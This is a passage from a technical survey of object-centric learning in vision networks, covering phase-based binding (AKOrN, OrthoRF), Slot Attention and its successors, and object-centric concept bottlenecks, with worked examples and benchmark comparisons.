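With two inputs at 0° and one at 180°, the provisional output points to 0°. The matches are 1, 1 and 0, and the final output is 2, the same as before. The two rules can give different outputs in other cases, but they performed about equally well. On Pascal VOC, cosine binding scored 0.40 and the older rule scored 0.41. On photographs of food, cosine binding scored 0.52 and the older rule scored 0.48. Without any binding rule, the model did no better than simply dividing the image into rectangles.

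This supports the idea that weighting inputs by their alignment is what separates the objects. It makes the rule easier to interpret, but doesn't show what a particular trained network has learned to represent. The weighting also requires the network to compute a match for every connection, which raised memory use from 240 to 8,400 megabytes and the time for a training step from 70 to 380 milliseconds.

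### Oscillators that pull each other into line

In Rotating Features, the directions come from a single pass through the network. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, let them settle over many steps. Their model, AKOrN, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. It builds on Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how oscillators synchronise:

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

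*θᵢ* is the angle of oscillator *i*, and the dot marks its rate of change. On its own, the oscillator would turn at speed *ωᵢ*, but every other oscillator *j* also affects it. A positive *Jᵢⱼ* draws the two angles together, and a negative one drives them apart. The sine makes this effect zero when the angles are equal.

AKOrN uses a version in which each oscillator is a vector **x**ᵢ of length 1:

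$$\dot{\mathbf x}_i=\Omega_i\mathbf x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf x_i}\Big(\mathbf c_i+\sum_j \mathbf J_{ij}\mathbf x_j\Big)$$

The term Ωᵢ**x**ᵢ is the oscillator's own rotation, so Ωᵢ corresponds to *ωᵢ*. The vector **c**ᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer and pulls the oscillator in a particular direction. Each **J**ᵢⱼ**x**ⱼ is the pull from another oscillator, where **J**ᵢⱼ is a matrix that the network learns, or computes from the current input if it uses attention. Proj removes the part of the total pull that points along **x**ᵢ, because that part would only change the length of **x**ᵢ.

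For example, let **x**ᵢ be (1,0) and the total pull be (3,4). The projection removes the 3 and leaves (0,4). If we ignore the oscillator's own rotation, a step of size 0.1 moves it to (1,0.4), and rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.93,0.37), a turn of 22°. After a fixed number of steps, a readout computes weighted sums of the oscillators and passes on the lengths of those sums. Rotating every oscillator by the same amount can leave these lengths unchanged, so the readout can learn to respond only to the oscillators' relative directions.

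Every oscillator has length 1, so its length can't indicate that a feature is absent. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the model to do poorly on tasks that require remembering whether something occurred.

On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects and backgrounds, AKOrN scored 0.885 on the adjusted Rand index, and the best slot-based model in the comparison scored 0.929. AKOrN scored slightly higher on unfamiliar shapes and materials (0.877 against 0.865) but lower on camouflaged objects (0.770 against 0.862). After training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached a mean best overlap of 0.52 on Pascal VOC, the highest in the comparison. On the more crowded COCO photographs, it scored 0.31 and the best slot-based model scored 0.35.

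Miyato and colleagues also tested AKOrN on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than those in training. It solved 89.5% of them, compared with 5% for an ordinary transformer and 34% for a comparable model with repeated attention but no oscillators. To reach 89.5%, AKOrN ran each puzzle from 4,096 random starting points and kept one answer. With more settling steps but without selecting among answers, it solved 52%, which is a fairer comparison with the 34%.

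The selection used a number called the energy, which is low when the oscillators align with their inputs and with each other in the way their connections require. Low-energy answers were usually correct, and choosing the lowest-energy answer worked better than a majority vote. The energy helps identify bad answers without checking them, but one number for a whole puzzle doesn't show which square is wrong or why.

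AKOrN was also unusually robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One version classified 59% of images correctly after tiny changes designed to fool it, while a standard network fell to 0%. On unaltered images, that version scored 89% and the standard network 94%. This robustness is useful, but it doesn't show that people can interpret the phases.

### Successors in 2026

Several 2026 papers reuse these oscillators. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) applies a modified AKOrN to harder Sudoku puzzles, and *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds small language models with explicit phases. With 5 million parameters, these models beat a transformer by about 0.01 bits per byte on computer code, but with 1 million the transformer did better. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) instead uses a spiking network,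 which separates a ring from a square by making the units for the two shapes fire in alternating time windows.

OrthoRF does the most to make phases readable. Touska and colleagues modified Rotating Features so that each object tends to occupy one axis of the vector space. They made the axes compete for every feature and added a training penalty that grows when two axes carry similar information. Both changes were necessary for good results. A reader can find an object without clustering by checking where the value on its axis exceeds a threshold.

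This also allows one pixel to belong to two objects. On images of four overlapping shapes, a network with five axes reached a mean best overlap of 0.98 when the scoring included overlapping regions. Rotating Features scored 0.80, partly because its clustering step allows only one label per pixel. OrthoRF could also fill in hidden parts of shapes, probably from what it had learned about them in training.

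On a set of images with two to four shapes, OrthoRF scored 0.83 on the adjusted Rand index, Rotating Features 0.74 and AKOrN 0.71. However, OrthoRF needs at least as many axes as there are objects. With three axes for four shapes, it scored 0.65, while Rotating Features scored 0.94.

When each object has its own axis, each row of the matrix becomes a slot. So the phase-based network that is easiest to interpret is close to a slot-based one.

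Touska and colleagues call the result more interpretable, citing angles and masks as evidence. Features of the same object lay within about 1° of the object's average direction, compared with 17° for Rotating Features. This is good evidence that the code is tidier, but they didn't test whether people could use the code to predict or correct the network.

### What a phase map shows

Colouring each pixel by its phase produces a map of the objects that is easy to read at a glance. The map also shows where the grouping is doubtful. In the Complex AutoEncoder, areas where two objects overlap tend to get phases between those of the two objects. In Rotating Features, directions lie further from any cluster where objects overlap, at their edges and where the model is wrong. This could help someone find errors, although Löwe and colleagues didn't use it to correct any.

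Turning the map into a list of objects usually requires a separate clustering step. The common method, k-means, requires a researcher to specify the number of clusters. Other methods can use a distance threshold instead, but a researcher still has to choose it. Miyato and colleagues clustered AKOrN's readout features instead of its oscillators, so the model's high scores don't show that the oscillators' directions are readable.

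Phases can also show that a group of features belongs together, but not that the group is, say, an apple. In the 2023 paper, Löwe and colleagues tried to use the phases to name objects. They trained a classifier on the autoencoder's compressed middle layer to list the objects in the image, and gave each class its own direction. They then labelled each pixel with the class whose direction matched it best.

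With one digit and one shape, the labelled regions overlapped the true ones by 0.79 on average, twice the 0.39 from assigning the labels at random. With one digit and two shapes, the overlap was 0.23, slightly worse than random. The classifier's list was still 99% accurate, and the output separated the objects well, with a score of 0.87. The network could therefore represent what was present and where the objects were, but the phases didn't reliably connect the two.

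Another difficulty arises when two objects share a feature. If a red apple and a red pear activate the same red unit, that unit needs two phases at once. If the apple's phase is 0° and the pear's is 90°, the two arrows for red add up to one at 45°, which looks like part of a third object. If the pear's phase is 180°, the arrows cancel and leave no usable direction.

Convolutional layers mostly avoid this conflict because they have a separate red unit at each position in the image. It remains where objects overlap and in a compressed layer that has no positions. The conflict might help explain why the naming experiment failed with three objects, but Löwe and colleagues say only that the layer didn't separate objects clearly enough. OrthoRF has an advantage where objects overlap, since two of its axes can be active for the same pixel.

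### Changing the phases

A direct test of whether the network uses phase to bind features would be to swap the phases of red and green in the representation of a red apple and a green pear, without changing their strengths, and check whether the output changes to a green apple and a red pear. None of the experiments above makes this swap, although some come close.

Löwe and colleagues rotated all the input phases of the Complex AutoEncoder by the same amount. As their mathematics guarantees, the output phases rotated too and the reconstructed image stayed the same. This confirms that absolute phase doesn't affect the image, but the rotation leaves every pairing intact. They also grouped the features in the middle of the network by phase and retrained the decoder to reconstruct images from one group at a time, which produced accurate images of single objects. This is strong evidence that objects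 can be decoded from the phase groups, but weaker evidence that the original network uses those groups causally, because the decoder was retrained.

The closest test comes from Muzellec and colleagues, whose network KomplexNet identifies the two handwritten digits in an image. It starts with random phases and synchronises them over about 15 steps, using connections learned with the help of masks that showed which pixels belonged to which digit. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network without phases, and with networks whose phases were random or set from the true masks. KomplexNet was 10 to 15% more accurate than the ordinary network on noisy or overlapping digits. On clean images, it did about as well as the network with phases from the true masks.

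Muzellec and colleagues trained each of these networks separately, so the comparison mainly shows that good phases help a network that has learned with them. KomplexNet's accuracy over time is more informative. It starts lower than the ordinary network's and overtakes it after five to seven steps. In the version without feedback, the strengths of the first-layer features stay fixed and only the phases change, so the improvement must come from the phases.

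This is evidence of causal use, but only for the grouping as a whole. A more specific test would give one stroke of a digit the other digit's phase and check whether the network then reports the two digits predicted from that change.

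## Slot Attention: giving each object its own vector

The most readable phase network, OrthoRF, gives each object its own axis, which is close to giving it its own slot. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, a module that takes one feature vector for each location in an image and sorts these vectors into a small set of slots. All the slots have the same format, and any slot can hold any object.

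### How the slots divide an image

The module works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, it draws a random starting vector for each slot. All slots use the same bell curve, whose centre and width the network learns.
2. Learned matrices compute a query from each slot, and a key and a value from the features at each location.
3. Each slot gets a score at each location: the dot product of the slot's query with the location's key, divided by √*D*, where *D* is the length of these vectors.
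4. At each location, a softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot takes the average of all the values, weighted by its shares.
6. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old vector to give the new one, and the next round starts at step 2.

With *i* for the location and *j* for the slot, steps 3 to 5 are

$$m_{ij}=\frac{k_i\cdot q_j}{\sqrt D},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{m_{il}}},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

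In this example, two patches of the fruit picture show the red apple and one shows the green pear. Their features, in the order red, green, apple, pear, are (1,0,1,0), (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). Suppose slot A starts at (0.6,0.4,0.5,0.5) and slot B at (0.5,0.5,0.3,0.7). To keep the arithmetic short, the keys are the patch features doubled, the queries are the slot vectors doubled, the values are the features themselves, and each average replaces the slot's old vector. Doubling both vectors multiplies their dot product by 4, and dividing by √4 leaves each score at twice the dot product of the slot and the patch. For slot A and an apple patch, the score is 2 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 2.2.

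| | Apple patch 1 | Apple patch 2 | Pear patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of slot A | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Score of slot B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Share of slot A | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Share of slot B | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.646 |

Slot A's shares sum to 1.646, and 1.292 of that comes from the apple, so slot A's new vector is (0.78,0.22,0.78,0.22). Slot B becomes (0.52,0.48,0.52,0.48), still almost an even mixture. But the new vectors give more distinct scores in the next round. After three rounds, slot A is (0.92,0.08,0.92,0.08) and slot B is (0.26,0.74,0.26,0.74), so A describes a red apple and B mostly a green pear.

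This works because the softmax is taken across slots. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights would sum to 1 across the locations, so a high weight for one slot wouldn't reduce the other's. With the same starting vectors, three rounds of ordinary attention give a red–green split of 0.98 to 0.02 in slot A and 0.84 to 0.16 in slot B, so both slots end up with the apple and the pear has none. When Locatello and colleagues switched the real module to ordinary attention's normalization, performance dropped significantly.

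The slots start as random vectors because two slots with the same vector would get the same scores and the same averages, so they would stay identical in every round. This randomness also means slot 2 has no fixed meaning. It may hold the apple on one run and the pear on the next, so a reader has to look at its contents each time.

The features of each apple patch already encoded both "red" and "apple", so the module only had to group the patches. Slot Attention therefore binds features by grouping image locations. If a patch covers parts of both fruits, its features are mixed, and the slots can leave unclear which features belong to which fruit.

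### Why the slots settle on objects

Nothing in the six steps refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues point out that the module itself could cluster the image by object, colour or region, and that the training task has to make it cluster by object.

"Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" mainly trains the network to reconstruct images. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that shows where the picture applies. The network blends the pictures according to their masks, and training reduces the difference between the blend and the original image.

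Dividing the image by object makes this easier because the parts of an object have a lot in common. A slot that covers the whole apple can store one colour and one outline. If two slots each cover half of the apple, both must store its colour. A slot that covers half an apple and half a pear must store two colours and two partial outlines. When slots have limited room, dividing the image in these ways tends to leave more error.

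In 2020, Slot Attention worked very well on simple computer-generated scenes. The table gives adjusted Rand index scores, excluding the background. CLEVR6 contains rendered solids, Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes contains blocks like those in Tetris. IODINE and MONet are earlier models that also give objects separate vectors. The last row shows results for an ordinary network that produces its slots in a fixed order.

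| | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.995 |
| IODINE | 0.988 | 0.767 | 0.992 |
| MONet | 0.962 | 0.904 | – |
| Fixed-order network | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.251 |

Slot Attention was often no more accurate than its predecessors, but it trained much faster. Training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours, while IODINE needed about a week on the same kind of hardware. Without its learned parts, the module reduces to a version of soft k-means, a standard clustering method, and its score on CLEVR6 fell to 0.755.

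The score of 0.995 on Tetrominoes leaves out one of the five training runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes. That run had a much higher reconstruction error, so a researcher could spot it without knowing the true objects. Other differences between runs are harder to notice. In one experiment on CLEVR6 with 11 slots, one run in five gave the background its own slot, although Slot Attention typically spreads it evenly over all of them. Findings about one trained network's slots may therefore not apply to another, even one trained with identical settings.

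A researcher also has to choose the number of slots. Some objects must share a slot if there are too few. The module usually leaves extra slots empty, and Locatello and colleagues found that having too many did only slight harm on CLEVR6. But an extra slot can also take part of an object that another slot should hold whole. *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots to address this, and *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) tackles the splitting of objects in video.

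Slots may divide a scene sensibly but differently from how a person would, because training a model to reconstruct its input doesn't determine whether a slot should hold a whole car or just a wheel. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) therefore describes its slots as object-centric components, with no guarantee that each is a physical object.

Textures cause a different difficulty because reconstructing pixels rewards a network for matching every detail, and areas of similar colour can be easier to describe than whole objects. Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. Their tests also suggest that it relies partly on colour, since it scored 0.694 on a version of Multi-dSprites with only white shapes.

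### From pixels to pretrained features

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which made slots useful for photographs. Instead of pixels, its decoder predicts the features that DINO, the pretrained vision transformer, computes for each patch. A dog's head and back may have very different pixels but similar DINO features, which makes it easier for one slot to describe both. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) says this approach has gradually become a new paradigm for the field.

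How the slots divide an image into objects therefore also depends largely on another network, DINO. Because DINO can already group patches (discussed in the section on pretrained vision transformers), success on photographs is weaker evidence for Slot Attention alone.

Later models improved on DINOSAUR. *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well slot models work on data unlike their training data. Its model, FT-DINOSAUR, also adjusts the pretrained encoder during training. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) reports a mean best overlap on COCO photographs of 0.36 for FT-DINOSAUR and 0.28 for a version of DINOSAUR with newer DINOv2 features. Even at 0.36, the masks in crowded photographs often miss much of an object or include much that lies outside it.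 *MUFASA* (2026) extends Slot Attention to several layers of the encoder.

In video, a model can pass its slots from one frame to the next. SAVi and SAVi++ do this to track objects, so a person who has identified the apple's slot in one frame may find the apple in the same slot in the next. If two slots exchange objects during the video, any labels a person gave them become wrong. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists VideoSAUR, SOLV and SlotContrast as models that combine slots with pretrained features on real video. It also studies how slot quality affects models that predict what will happen next and plan actions.

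### What is inside a slot

Each slot has a mask, which shows where the object is, and a vector, which describes the object. The mask is an image that anyone can inspect, but the vector is a list of numbers, and a clean mask doesn't make those numbers any easier to interpret.

The mask shows which locations the slot drew on, but the encoder has often already mixed information between locations. A vector taken only from the apple's patches can therefore contain information about the pear. Locatello and colleagues suggested that attention masks could help with debugging, but said that more work was needed to establish how well the masks explain a network's predictions.

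Their second task is a better test of the vectors because it checks whether features are paired correctly as well as whether they are present. They trained a network to predict each object's properties from its slot, and counted a prediction as correct only if shape, material, colour and size all matched the same object. The network did as well as or better than an earlier method designed for such predictions. This shows that object properties can be decoded from the slots, but these slots had been trained on exactly those labels.

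One of the difficult scenes they picked out contains an error that looks like a failure of binding. After three rounds, the network described a small purple rubber sphere as cyan, and there was a small cyan rubber cube nearby. The colour was correct after a fourth round. After a fifth, the position was also correct to within about a quarter of a unit, in a scene six units wide. The cyan may have come from the cube, and the slots suggest where to look for the fault, since one could check whether the sphere's slot also attended to the cube.

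Even a slot that perfectly describes one object may spread each property over many entries. Suppose an object has colour 3 and size 1 on some scale, and its slot stores their sum and difference, (4,2). Both properties can be recovered from the slot, but changing the first entry to 5 in order to change only the colour would also change the size, giving colour 3.5 and size 1.5. Researchers call such a code entangled.

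Disentanglement scores measure this. A common method trains a predictor for each known property and checks which entries each predictor relies on. The score is high if each entry matters for only one property. In the example, the score would be low even if both predictors were perfectly accurate, because each needs both entries.

*Neural Systematic Binder* (2022) introduces SysBinder, a model that divides each slot into blocks intended to hold different properties, such as colour and shape. After the slots compete for locations as usual, a separate small recurrent network updates each block. As *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) explains, each block also has its own codebook, a learned list of typical vectors, and the model replaces the block with a weighted mixture of these vectors. If the colour codebook contains red as (1,0) and green as (0,1), and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the block becomes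 (0.9,0.1). Because the colour block is limited to such mixtures, it can less easily carry details of shape as well.

Blocks would also allow a precise intervention. Swapping only the colour blocks of the apple and the pear should produce a green apple and a red pear. But the blocks are unlabelled, so a person first has to find out which one holds colour, and nothing guarantees that any of them does.

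*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains why. Unlabelled data don't determine a unique way to separate properties, so a model needs further assumptions. Many methods favour properties that vary independently, but the concepts people use are often correlated, such as "apple" and "red". Such a method might therefore separate these concepts differently than a person would. The paper proposes using a small amount of supervision to tie parts of the slot to chosen concepts. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) also connects slots to the meanings of objects, while *LinSlot* (2026) looks for attributes without labels, assuming that they correspond to directions in the slot's vector.

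### When slots provably recover the objects

A model may not need labels to separate one object from another, even if labels help it separate an object's properties. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which a model must recover the true objects without labels. They assume that a scene has several true slots, each with the same number of properties, and that an unknown process meeting two conditions turns these slots into an image.

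The first is compositionality, which means that every pixel depends on at most one slot. The second is irreducibility, which prevents a slot from containing two unrelated things. To define it, Brady and colleagues look at how each pixel changes when the numbers in a slot change. Suppose a slot has two numbers, the first of which affects only one pixel and the second only another. The rows of sensitivities are

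$$(1,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(0,1).$$

The rank of a set of rows is the number of independent directions among them. Each of the two pixels' rows has rank 1, and together they have rank 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the pixels share no information and count as separate objects. If we add a third pixel that depends on both numbers, with the row (1,1), the three rows together still have rank 2. However we divide the three pixels into two groups, one group has rank 1 and the other has rank 2. Since 1 + 2 is more than 2, the groups share information, and the three pixels count as one object.

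The model must also be invertible, meaning that its slots contain everything needed to rebuild the image, and its reconstruction must be compositional. The theorem then guarantees that each of its slots matches exactly one true slot.

The proof relies on each slot having just enough space for one object. If one slot held everything needed for pixels from two objects, the slots together wouldn't have enough space for the whole scene, so the model couldn't be invertible. If part of that information were in another slot, some pixel would depend on two slots, and the reconstruction wouldn't be compositional. Unlike many earlier proofs of this kind, this one doesn't require the objects to be statistically independent, so it allows for scenes where chairs appear mostly beside tables.

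Real images easily break these conditions. The colour of a pixel in the apple's shadow depends on both the apple and the table, and no model can rebuild an object that is completely hidden behind another. The theorem also applies only to a model that already meets the conditions, and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. But Brady and colleagues found that existing models recovered the true slots better when they came closer to meeting the conditions. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) later looked for a more general principle.

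The match holds only up to an invertible function inside each slot, which is the important limit for interpretability. For example, such a function could replace colour and size with their sum and difference. A model could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and separate the objects perfectly, even if nobody could interpret the individual entries of its slots.

### The case for segmentation models instead

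Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that if slots mainly serve to separate objects, a tool that separates them better might make slots unnecessary. They compared slot models with two segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from example masks. SAM trained on 11 million images and HQES on about 151,000. The test scenes, from the MOVi datasets, show scanned real objects on detailed backgrounds, with up to 10 objects in MOVi-C and up to 23 in MOVi-E. Neither segmentation model had trained on such scenes.

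| | MOVi-C, Rand index | MOVi-C, best overlap | MOVi-E, Rand index | MOVi-E, best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR (slots) | 0.733 | 0.442 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
| HQES | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.872 | 0.638 |
| SAM | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.697 |

The gap is much larger when measured by best overlap. The Rand index leaves out background pixels, so it doesn't penalise a slot whose mask visibly spills over the edge of the object.

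Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to classify images. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out one object at a time, puts it on a grey background, and passes it to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. CLIP never receives the original background's pixels, so they can't influence its description of the object, a guarantee that slots don't offer.

On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, CLIP alone got 83.6% right on the worst group of images. OCCAM reached 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and 96.0% with masks from HQES, but it chose which object to classify by picking the cutout that made CLIP most confident in the correct answer. This would be impossible in practice, where the answer is unknown. Selecting the relevant object was harder than separating the objects. When OCCAM chose without the answer, its scores fell to 83.8% and 86.8%. On another dataset, ImageNet-9,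 the HQES version then did worse than CLIP alone, at 88.6% compared with 91.9%.

The same method also helped find a fault in how researchers interpret CounterAnimals, a dataset of animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in unusual ones. CLIP does 15 percentage points worse on the unusual images, which seems to show that it relies on backgrounds. But when Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, a gap of 8.5 points remained. They concluded that the animals in the unusual images may themselves be harder to recognise. Isolating objects was useful for this diagnosis, but the result isn't evidence for slots, because the masks came from HQES.

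One defence of slot models is that they can learn without masks, which segmentation models need for training. This could help with data that nobody has labelled with masks, and Locatello and colleagues suggested applying Slot Attention to speech, text and graphs. Rubinstein and colleagues respond that the field has no good reason to avoid supervision when it is available. But they acknowledge that the older, synthetic benchmarks are useful because researchers know each object's true position and colour, and can check whether a model represents them separately. Another defence is that a mask gives only an object's outline, so OCCAM still needs CLIP to describe what is inside it, and CLIP's vector for an apple is no easier to interpret than a slot.

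The more serious complaint is that the field had little evidence for its promised benefits, such as learning from fewer examples. Defenders of slots have since tried to provide that evidence.

### Slots compared with ordinary features

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, including Maximilian Seitzer, the lead author of the DINOSAUR paper, ran the most careful comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). They created scenes in which every object combines a few properties, and kept 20% of the combinations out of training. For instance, a network might see red cubes and blue spheres in training, but blue cubes only in the test. The researchers then trained transformers to answer questions about the images, using either 256 patch vectors from DINOv2 or seven slots made from the same features.

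A third version used ordinary attention to compress the DINOv2 vectors to seven, to check whether any benefit came just from having fewer vectors. The table shows accuracy on new combinations in scenes modelled on CLEVRTex. In the harder settings, the models were trained on fewer combinations.

| Question-answering model | Image representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 patches | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
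| 2 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 68.3% | 54.0% | 47.7% |
| 2 layers | 7 slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 5 layers | 256 patches | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| 5 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 78.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% |
| 5 layers | 7 slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots have a clear advantage over patches with the small question-answering model, and their smaller number of vectors can't explain it. Most of the advantage disappears with the larger model, which suggests that patches contain much of the same information but that a small network can extract it more easily from slots. This is good evidence about decoding, and easy decoding is close to what interpretability researchers want from a representation, since they prefer simple probes. However, the evidence comes mainly from one kind of scene. On the other two datasets, the difference between slots and patches ranged from 3.5 points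 in favour of patches to 1.6 in favour of slots.

Slots also needed fewer training images, which addresses part of Rubinstein and colleagues' complaint. *STORM* (2026) found that in robot manipulation, slots trained in advance and then frozen did about as well as ordinary pretrained features in familiar conditions and notably better in unfamiliar ones. Training the slots from scratch on the robot's task made performance much worse.

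Singh and colleagues tested slots on a wider range of real images and got less favorable results. They connected several slot models to language models and asked questions about photographs. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, seven slots from the DINOv2 version of DINOSAUR gave 66% accuracy on VQAv2, a general test, compared with 75% for 196 DINOv2 patches. Slots ought to help on SugarCrepe, where the model has to reject captions with changes such as swapped attributes, but they scored 78% and the patches scored 88%. The comparison didn't match the number of vectors, so some of the loss may come from representing a photograph with only seven.

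They also found that good masks don't guarantee useful vectors. Of the four models they compared, FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks on COCO but the lowest accuracy on VQAv2.

Singh and colleagues' most revealing test for interpretability examined which slots an answer depends on. We would expect an answer about the apple's colour, for example, to depend on the apple's slot. They measured how sensitive each answer was to small changes in each slot. They then selected as many of the most influential slots as there were relevant objects, and measured how well the slots' masks overlapped those objects. A wrong answer scored zero.

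Singh and colleagues' own model did best in this test, answering 71% of the questions correctly. Its average overlap score was 0.41 when they ignored which slots influenced the answer, but only 0.16 when they counted just the most influential slots. So in many cases the model outlined the right objects and answered correctly, but its answer seemed to depend mostly on other slots.

This result is a reason for caution about using a slot model's masks to explain its outputs. It is weaker evidence about which slots the model causally uses, because sensitivity to a tiny change can differ from the effect of removing or replacing a slot. The scores also depend on how researchers measure influence. When they retested six models with a second method, the scores fell by roughly a third, although the ranking of the models stayed similar.

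## Classifiers and game agents made to decide through named objects

Singh and colleagues found that a slot model could outline the right objects and answer correctly, even though its answer seemed to depend on other slots. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this. It is a layer that scores human-named concepts, such as "apple" or "red", and the model must base its decision entirely on those scores.

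Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models under that name in 2020. One part of the model turns an image into a list of concept scores. The other, usually a linear classifier, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

### One list of concepts for several objects

Concept bottlenecks for photographs usually score the whole image at once, which brings back the superposition catastrophe. In the fruit example, the list "red, green, apple, pear" names each concept clearly but doesn't show which colour belongs to which fruit.

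*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) proposes describing each object separately. Its method, OCB, has four steps:

1. A pretrained detector proposes boxes around objects. OCB drops boxes that are very small, very large or uncertain, and when two boxes overlap heavily it keeps the more certain one. A researcher sets the maximum number of boxes.
2. SpLiCE, a method built on CLIP, describes the whole image and each box with a few words from a large vocabulary, and gives each word a strength.
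3. OCB combines these descriptions into one list.
4. A linear classifier computes the answer from the list. This is the only part that needs training.

Step 3 determines whether each color stays paired with its fruit. Suppose the apple's box gives (1,0,1,0) and the pear's box gives (0,1,0,1), in the order red, green, apple, pear. OCB can add the descriptions, take the highest value for each concept, or count how many boxes contain it. All three methods combine the separate descriptions into (1,1,1,1), which doesn't show which fruit is red. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* acknowledges that these methods can make it unclear which object a concept refers to.

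OCB can also place the descriptions side by side, which keeps each object's concepts together. But a linear classifier still can't use the pairing reliably, because it doesn't know which fruit will come first. The red apple and green pear give one of these two lists:

$$(1,0,1,0,\;0,1,0,1)\quad\text{or}\quad(0,1,0,1,\;1,0,1,0)$$

The green apple and red pear give one of these:

$$(0,1,1,0,\;1,0,0,1)\quad\text{or}\quad(1,0,0,1,\;0,1,1,0)$$

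Adding the two lists in each pair entry by entry gives a list of eight ones. Whatever weights the classifier uses, its scores for the two pairs therefore have the same total, so it can't put both lists of the first pair above a threshold and both lists of the second pair below it. The lists contain the necessary information, but the classifier is too simple to extract it.

One remedy is to join the concepts before making the decision. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses Slot Attention to separate objects and small classifiers to name each object's properties. It then joins the names into features such as "small metal cube" and classifies an image by comparing it with earlier cases. Like the combination units for "red apple", these features multiply in number with each added property. The method limits this by selecting which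 combinations to keep. For example, if material doesn't matter for spheres, it can keep "small sphere" without distinguishing metal from rubber. Training the property classifiers requires labels for individual objects.

### What OCB gains, and where the gain comes from

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* introduces COCOLogic to test reasoning about several objects. The dataset consists of COCO photographs sorted into ten classes by logical rules. A "Rural Animal Scene", for instance, contains a cow, horse or sheep but no person. A "Pair of Pets" contains exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird.

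The table compares OCB with two concept bottlenecks that describe only the whole image. The "longer list" version uses about as many active concepts as OCB. This tests whether OCB benefits just from having more concepts. Mask R-CNN is a detector trained on COCO's object categories, and SAM is the general segmentation model from the previous section. The scores for COCOLogic and SUN397, a collection of scenes, are accuracies. The others are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain a category above those that don't.

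| | Whole image | Whole image, longer list | OCB with SAM | OCB with Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| COCO, detailed categories | 59.2% | 61.7% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.7% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 82.4% | 82.9% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| SUN397 | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

OCB does better on every dataset, and a longer list of concepts doesn't account for the difference. But this is weak evidence that binding is responsible, because none of COCOLogic's ten rules depends on which features belong to the same object. A complete list of the categories in a photograph would be enough to determine its class, so the benchmark tests detection and logic more than binding.

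The best score on COCOLogic came from adding the descriptions together, which discards the pairing. Placing the descriptions side by side, with the same number of boxes, scored 66.3%. Adding a single box to the description of the whole image achieved about nine tenths of the total gain, reaching 67.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a closer look at one important object. The advantage over the longer list also depends heavily on the detector, shrinking from 8.8 points to 2.4 when SAM replaces Mask R-CNN.

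These comparisons are all between concept bottlenecks, so they don't show how much accuracy OCB loses compared with an opaque classifier. The evidence that OCB is easier to interpret consists of examples. In one photograph, the boxes added a fork and a wine glass that the description of the whole image had missed. In another, they showed that there were two pelicans. These details are useful, but the experiments didn't test whether they help people predict or correct the classifier.

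### When a named concept carries unnamed information

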